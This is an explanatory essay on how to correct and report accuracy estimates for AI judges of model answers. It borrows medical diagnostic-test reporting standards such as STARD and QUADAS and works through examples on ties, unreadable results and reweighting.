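Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 60% of a model's answers, the share of correct answers, corrected for the judge's errors, is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

The correction still works if the share of correct answers changes. Suppose people measured the judge's error rates on that model and then used the judge on a better model, which gets 90% of its answers right. The judge accepts 84% of the better model's answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), and the formula returns 90%. Subtracting the ten points by which the judge overstated the first model would instead give 74%.

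Estimating the judge's error rates requires human labels, which could have been used to measure the model directly. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it must be right more than 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than a score from the human labels alone. When nine in ten answers are correct, that threshold is about 93%. The conference poster for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that no judge tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision.

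As with the coding agents, the correction is wrong if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes on the new answers, as it does with spectrum bias. Suppose half of a new model's answers are correct, but its mistakes are subtler, so the judge rejects only 50% of them. The judge accepts 70% of all the answers, and the formula, still using a specificity of 70%, gives 67% as the share of correct answers instead of 50%.

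Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Mistral Large judged Qwen 2.5's and Gemma 3's answers to biology questions from a multiple-choice exam. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 1.09 for Gemma 3. A judge that guesses would get a sum of 1, and a perfect judge would get 2.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
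|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using one set of error rates for both models more than doubled the raw score's error and still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler got better results with a method that adjusts the judge's scores using labels from the model under test and relies less on the judge when the judge is inaccurate. That method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of five.

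The correction fails completely if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer transactions in which the judge flagged nothing but people confirmed 23 defects.

With an accurate judge, the correction can be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction hardly changes a raw rate of 20%, which is typical for pairs of AI reviewers. It lowers a raw rate of 6%, typical when at least one reviewer was human, to about 3.3%, because false positives make up much of such a low rate. The correction did not change the study's main conclusions.

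### Reweighting to the cases in use

If the judge's accuracy differs between types of item, a researcher can measure it separately for each type and weight the results by how common the types are in use:

weight of a type = its share of items in use / its share of the validation set.

In the example from the beginning, contested items get a weight of 2 (60% / 30%) and clear items a weight of 0.57 (40% / 70%), which lowers overall agreement from 81% to 72%. Reweighting can correct a sample with too few contested items, but it can't help if the researcher dropped all of them, because there are none left to weight.

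It also requires types that anyone can recognise without a human label, such as length, topic or the model that wrote the answer, so items can't be grouped by whether people would disagree about them. *CORA* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that operate phones, weights its calibration examples by how often each app appears in use. It limits the weights so that a few rare cases can't dominate, and it doesn't claim that the original guarantee still holds after reweighting.

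*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Pinterest uses to estimate each day what share of views went to posts that break a given rule. Violations are rare, so the system samples widely viewed posts and posts with high risk scores more often, then gives each one less weight to correct for the oversampling. A language model labels the sampled posts. In three policy areas, adding the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

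False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If one view in 1,000 goes to a violation and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its flags are false. Dobi and colleagues warn that a validation set collected for convenience will misstate the judge's error rates if risky posts are harder to label. They therefore have people check a random part of the same daily sample, so the error rates reflect the posts that users saw.

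## What medical reporting rules would require of AI judge studies

Readers can reweight a judge's score or correct it for errors only if they know which items the researchers tested and which they left out. Studies of medical tests often omitted basic facts about their patients, so in 2003 a group of researchers and editors published a 25-item checklist for reporting this kind of information, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, or STARD. The checklist appeared in two dozen journals, and more than 200 journals later adopted it.

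*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) expanded the list to 30 items. Two members of the group, Patrick Bossuyt and Jeroen Lijmer, had earlier measured how much flawed study designs inflate a test's apparent accuracy. The group started from the premise that sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, so a reader who doesn't know who the patients were can't tell whether a published figure will hold elsewhere.

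A version for artificial intelligence, STARD-AI, followed in 2025. It covers AI systems that diagnose patients, for example by finding a root fracture on a dental X-ray. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for STARD-AI, noted that researchers had published much of the evidence for such systems without any AI-specific reporting rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the additions include where the data came from, how people labelled them and whether anyone tested the system on outside data. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists length and a lack of detailed instructions among STARD-AI's drawbacks.

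### The items on case mix

When STARD is applied to a study of an AI judge, the judge is the "index test" (the test under evaluation), human labels are the reference standard, and the outputs to be judged take the place of patients. About a third of the STARD items concern case mix or awkward results, and each has a fairly natural counterpart in AI judge studies.

| STARD item | For a medical test | For an AI judge |
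|---|---|---|
| 6 | Eligibility criteria | Which prompts, models and responses could enter the sample |
| 7, 8 | How, where and when researchers found participants | Who wrote the responses, when, and whether another program picked them out first |
| 9 | Consecutive, random or convenience series | Every response from a set period, a random draw, or whatever was at hand |
| 15 | Handling of indeterminate results | Handling of ties, abstentions and "hard to say" |
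| 16 | Handling of missing results | Handling of skipped questions and judge outputs without a usable verdict |
| 19 | Flow diagram | Number of items collected, excluded for each reason, and scored |
| 21a | Severity of disease in the sick | How blatant or serious the bad responses were |
| 21b | Other diagnoses in people without the disease | How closely the good responses resembled bad ones |
| 23 | Cross-tabulation of test and reference results | Number of items with each combination of judge and human verdict |

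A consecutive series includes every eligible patient over a set period. Pavlou and colleagues point out that this stops researchers from choosing which patients to include. For a chatbot, the series could be every reply it gave on a particular day.

STARD includes items 21a and 21b because of spectrum bias, according to the EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with and without the target condition*. If the harmful responses in a study are all explicit bomb instructions and the harmless ones are all flat refusals, a safety judge could score almost perfectly on both and still miss a reply that refuses politely and then gives the key step.

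A flow diagram would have helped readers of Lee and colleagues' study of AI feedback, who have to estimate how many pairs the confidence filter removed.

### Reporting a flaw and judging its effect

A study can satisfy every STARD item and still be badly designed. Under STARD, researchers can compare the very sick with the very healthy as long as they describe what they did. Reviewers use a different tool, QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), to assess whether a design could distort the result. Its second version, QUADAS-2, covers patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study.

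QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now start by defining the ideal trial for their question, and later draw a flow diagram for each study. *Quadas-3* (2026) adds that reviewers rate each accuracy estimate instead of the study as a whole, and that a section on analysis replaces the one on flow and timing.

Studies of AI judges often publish several estimates, so it makes sense to rate each one separately. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded. For a reader who wants to know how often GPT-4 and a person would give the same verdict on any pair of answers, the 66% raises few concerns about selection. The 85% raises a serious concern because it leaves out 36% of the votes. An ideal trial for that reader would draw pairs at random from those GPT-4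 will judge in practice, have people label them without seeing its verdicts, and count every pair.

### Whether the checklist improved reporting

STARD seems to have helped a little. *Reporting quality of diagnostic accuracy studies* reviewed 16 evaluations covering 1,496 articles. Together, the six evaluations that compared articles from before and after STARD showed an average gain of 1.4 reported items out of 25 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 2.18). The EQUATOR Network (2015), which promotes good reporting in health research, describes slow progress in twelve leading journals, all but one of which endorsed STARD. The average study in those journals reported 11.9 items in 2000, 13.6 in 2004 and 15.3 in 2012. Some of these gains may come from a general improvement in standards, which comparisons over time can't separate from the checklist's effect.

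Reporting has also not improved on some of the items that matter most here. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, examined 114 studies from the journal *European Radiology*, which began encouraging authors to follow STARD in 2017. Between 2015 and 2019, the average number of items reported rose from 15.1 to 16.3 out of 29, and the share of studies with a flow diagram rose from 21% to 50%. But the share that explained how they had handled indeterminate results fell from 17% (7 of 42 studies) to 6% (4 of 72), which could be chance. The share describing other diagnoses in patients without the disease fell from 76% to 67%. Across both years, all the studies named their funders, but only 16% gave a cross-tabulation.

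Some researchers may not mention indeterminate results because they had none. Reporting also varies by field. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of 30 items, although only five mentioned following STARD. Still, a voluntary checklist for AI judges would probably improve reporting only modestly, and it might improve reporting of ties and exclusions the least.

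### Unreadable scans and discarded ties

Doctors can look for narrowed heart arteries with a CT scan instead of conventional angiography, which threads a thin tube into the arteries. Some CT scans are unreadable, especially where calcium has built up in the vessels. Researchers who drop those scans get a two-by-two table, with positive and negative scans in the rows and patients with and without narrowed arteries in the columns. Keeping the unreadable scans adds a third row to the table.

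The table below illustrates this for 1,000 patients. The numbers are worked back from pooled estimates in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014).

| CT scan | Narrowed arteries | No narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 438 | 57 |
| Unreadable | 31 | 67 |
| Negative | 9 | 398 |
| Total | 478 | 522 |

Without the unreadable scans, sensitivity is 438 / 447, or 98%, and specificity is 398 / 455, or 87%. A stricter method, called intention to diagnose, counts each unreadable scan as a false negative if the patient has narrowed arteries and as a false positive if not. This lowers sensitivity to 438 / 478, or 92%, and specificity to 398 / 522, or 76%.

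Schütz (2013) applied this method to published studies in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a dissertation based on a 2012 paper with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. Researchers in the 120 eligible studies had treated unreadable scans in very different ways, and 26 of the studies, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to fill in both kinds of table. Counting the unreadable scans lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the share of patients with disease whom the scan failed to identify roughly quadrupled, from 1.8% to 7.3%. The positive likelihood ratio fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

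Ma and colleagues argue that the stricter method, intention to diagnose, which counts unreadable results as errors, can also mislead. If a lab assistant accidentally contaminates a few urine samples, discarding them doesn't bias the estimate of the test's accuracy, but counting them as errors makes the test look worse than it is. Dropping unreadable results leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased as long as, among patients with the same true disease status, the chance of an unreadable result is unrelated to what the test would have shown. In simulations that met this condition, with 10% of results unreadable, intention to diagnose understated sensitivity and specificity by about 12% of their true values.

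The simulations can't show whether real CT scans meet the condition. If calcium makes some scans unreadable and others hard to read, the dropped scans would have produced errors more often than the rest, and 98% is too high. The 92% is best understood as a cautious lower figure, since some of the unreadable scans would have been read correctly had they been readable.

How a study counts unreadable results matters more when there are many of them. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of candidates for heart-valve replacement, doctors couldn't evaluate 78 of 285 vessels. Accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. Judging from the published figures, the researchers counted every unreadable vessel as positive, and only about eight of the 78 were diseased. Counting them as positive is sensible for a test meant to exclude disease, because an unreadable vessel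 needs another examination anyway. Negative results were right 95% of the time under either count.

Ties in chatbot comparisons resemble unreadable scans, particularly when researchers record a tie because the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. But human judges also call ties. In the CT studies, conventional angiography gave an unclear result in only about 0.1% of cases, so adding one row to the table was enough. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a three-by-three table when the reference standard is often unclear too. Zheng and colleagues' counts for the opening questions of MT-Bench fill in part of such a table, with the two possible winners combined into one row and one column.

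| | Person names a winner | Person calls a tie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 names a winner | 859 (730 the same, 129 opposite) | Unknown |
| GPT-4 calls a tie | Unknown | 156 |

The two unknown cells add up to 328 votes. With a full cross-tabulation, readers could calculate how often people agree with GPT-4 when it names a winner. They could also calculate an intention-to-diagnose score by dividing 730 by all the votes in which the person named a winner.

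Counting every tie as an error would go too far because a tie, unlike an unreadable scan, can be the correct result. But by Ma and colleagues' argument, dropping ties is hard to defend, because ties are more common between closely matched models, and AI judges and people most often name opposite winners on those same pairs.

### The AI studies side by side

The next table compares six validation studies covered earlier. "Use" means what the researchers did with the judge, or proposed to do with it.

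| Study | Items counted | Share kept | Agreement, all items → kept items | Human baseline filtered the same way? | Did use match the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | Human rater confident | About 21–29% (estimate) | Not given → 78% | No | No, the judge labelled all training pairs |
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | Judge and person both name a winner | 64% | 66% → 85% | Yes | Partly, since new pairs include ties |
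| *MeditronFO* | Clinicians unanimous | 43% | 62% → 77% | No, clinicians agree on every kept pair by definition | Partly, same patient cases but new answers |
| HealthBench | 34 consensus criteria | Most criteria left out | No physician labels for the rest → macro F1 of 0.71 | Yes | No, the judge grades every criterion |
| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4 | Judge certain | 17% | 68% → 86% | Partly, people chose their own certain items | Yes, if something else handles the rest |
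| Jung and colleagues, 90% target | Judge confident | 32% | About 78% → 90% | Yes, human agreement measured on kept and declined pairs | Yes, if people handle the rest |

All of these researchers disclosed the filter, but they differed in how much they told readers about its effect. Lee and colleagues stated which human ratings counted as confident, but not how many pairs they had removed or how the judge did on the full set. Zheng and colleagues printed agreement with and without the filter, with the number of votes under each percentage. They omitted only whether the human or the AI judge had called a tie when the other had not. *MeditronFO* reports the results for all pairs in an appendix, but its abstract doesn't mention the filter.

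OpenAI stated that its check of the HealthBench grader covered only the consensus criteria, but readers can't calculate how this restriction affected the score without physician labels for the other criteria. Dong and colleagues published the number of items GPT-4 was certain about, but their headline figure doesn't show how few there were. Jung and colleagues come closest to STARD's standard because they reported each agreement rate alongside the share of pairs judged.

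Much of the information disappears when other people quote the result. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a careful survey, urges researchers to validate their judges, yet it cites Zheng and colleagues as finding "over 80% agreement" without mentioning ties.

The same survey describes how researchers extend good results to cases nobody tested. Of 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual settings, 23 had compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team built a judge of dialogue in five languages and checked it against people only in English. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, relying on earlier work on its language coverage. Leaving out a whole language changes the mix of cases more than dropping ties does, and there is some evidence that it matters. The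 survey cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script.

### Reporting rules proposed for AI judges

TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, two health research guidelines for language models, don't yet have a dedicated item for automated judges, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise medical evidence. The paper follows both guidelines, so it describes the judge model, the prompt and the agreement between judges separately in its main text. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends publishing the judge's prompt and having people review a sample of its outputs. Those steps would make a study easier to repeat but wouldn't reveal whether hard cases had been filtered out.

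*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) adapts STARD-AI directly. It treats an AI judge as the index test, and a second AI judge plus clinicians as the reference standard. The clinicians reviewed the answers blinded, a detail that STARD requires studies to report. The second AI judge is a weaker part of the standard because two models can make the same mistake and so appear to confirm each other.

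The most detailed proposal for AI judges in general is *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), which has 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the criteria, the testing of early versions, the final judge and the evaluation of its scores. Chehbouni and colleagues want researchers to say whether their test set included hard cases, break down their results, disclose anything they excluded from the analysis, and consider what harm a wrong verdict could do. They also warn against assuming that earlier studies have validated a judge for a new task.

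A researcher could answer the questions in *LLJ Cards* without telling readers how many hard cases were tested. Someone with three hard items in a test set of 500 can truthfully say that it included hard cases. *LLJ Cards* doesn't require a flow diagram or cross-tabulation, and it has no separate question about ties or abstentions. STARD is more exact about numbers, while *LLJ Cards* covers more of the choices made before any data are collected, such as whose values the criteria reflect.

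Chehbouni and colleagues recommend combining a random sample with deliberately chosen hard cases, such as items on which annotators disagreed. This gives researchers enough hard cases to learn from, but it makes the overall agreement rate harder to interpret. A judge that matches people on 90% of clear items and 60% of contested ones would score 75% on a test set that is half contested. If only a tenth of the real workload is contested, the same judge would agree with people 87% of the time in use. Researchers therefore need to report results for the two groups separately or weight them by their share of the workload.

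*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, the multilingual survey, makes narrower recommendations. It recommends validating the judge on a representative sample in each target language and recording who the human raters were, including their language skills and expertise. These steps are close to what STARD requires for patients and reference standards, and following them would have exposed the checks done only in English.

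### What to report

Taken together, STARD and these proposals suggest a fairly short list for any study that compares an AI judge with people:

- where the items came from, and whether they were a random, consecutive or convenience sample
- how many items each rule removed, including rules applied before labelling, such as pairing strong models with weak ones
- a count of every combination of judge and human verdict, with ties and abstentions as verdicts of their own
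- agreement on all labelled items, next to any filtered figure
- a human baseline for the same items, scored against the same kind of target
- separate results for contested items and for costly errors, with the number of items in each group
- who the raters were, and whether they saw the judge's verdicts or discussed their own
- what happens in use to the kind of item the study left out.

People who quote a study often take the number from its abstract, and the MT-Bench abstract would have room for the main figures: agreement with and without ties, for GPT-4 and for people, and the share of votes in which at least one side called a tie (36% when GPT-4 was compared with people and 34% when people were compared with one another).

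### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

STARD assumes that a condition is either present or absent and that a reference standard can usually establish which. Medical reference standards are imperfect too. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of chest CT for COVID-19 that used a single swab test as its standard. The scans had a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 25%. The researchers acknowledged that the swab could miss early infections, so some apparent false alarms may have been real cases. Doctors can reduce this problem by combining several tests or by following patients to see who becomes ill.

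Some AI judge studies can check a verdict without relying on human raters, for instance by running a computer program to see whether it works. For a choice between two well-written summaries, there may be no later outcome to wait for and no better test to run. The human labels then define the target, and a different panel could define a different one. Medical researchers tend to describe the reference standard less fully than the test they are evaluating. Stahl and colleagues found that 98% of studies in *European Radiology* described the index test in enough detail for others to repeat it, but only 45% did so for the reference standard. The same omission would do more damage in studies of AI judges, where the result can depend heavily on who the raters were and what instructions they had.

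Sensitivity and specificity work for a judge that labels responses harmful or harmless. They don't work when a judge picks the better of two answers, because neither answer corresponds to having the disease in a medical test. For those tasks, researchers have to rely on the agreement rate and the full table of verdicts.

Patients arrive at a clinic whether or not anyone is running a study, which gives "consecutive patients" a clear meaning. Researchers who test an AI judge often write the prompts and choose the models themselves, so there may be no natural mix of cases to sample. A company that already runs a chatbot can sample its logs. But the developer of a new benchmark has to state which future use the sample is meant to resemble, and someone has to check that claim once the judge is in use.
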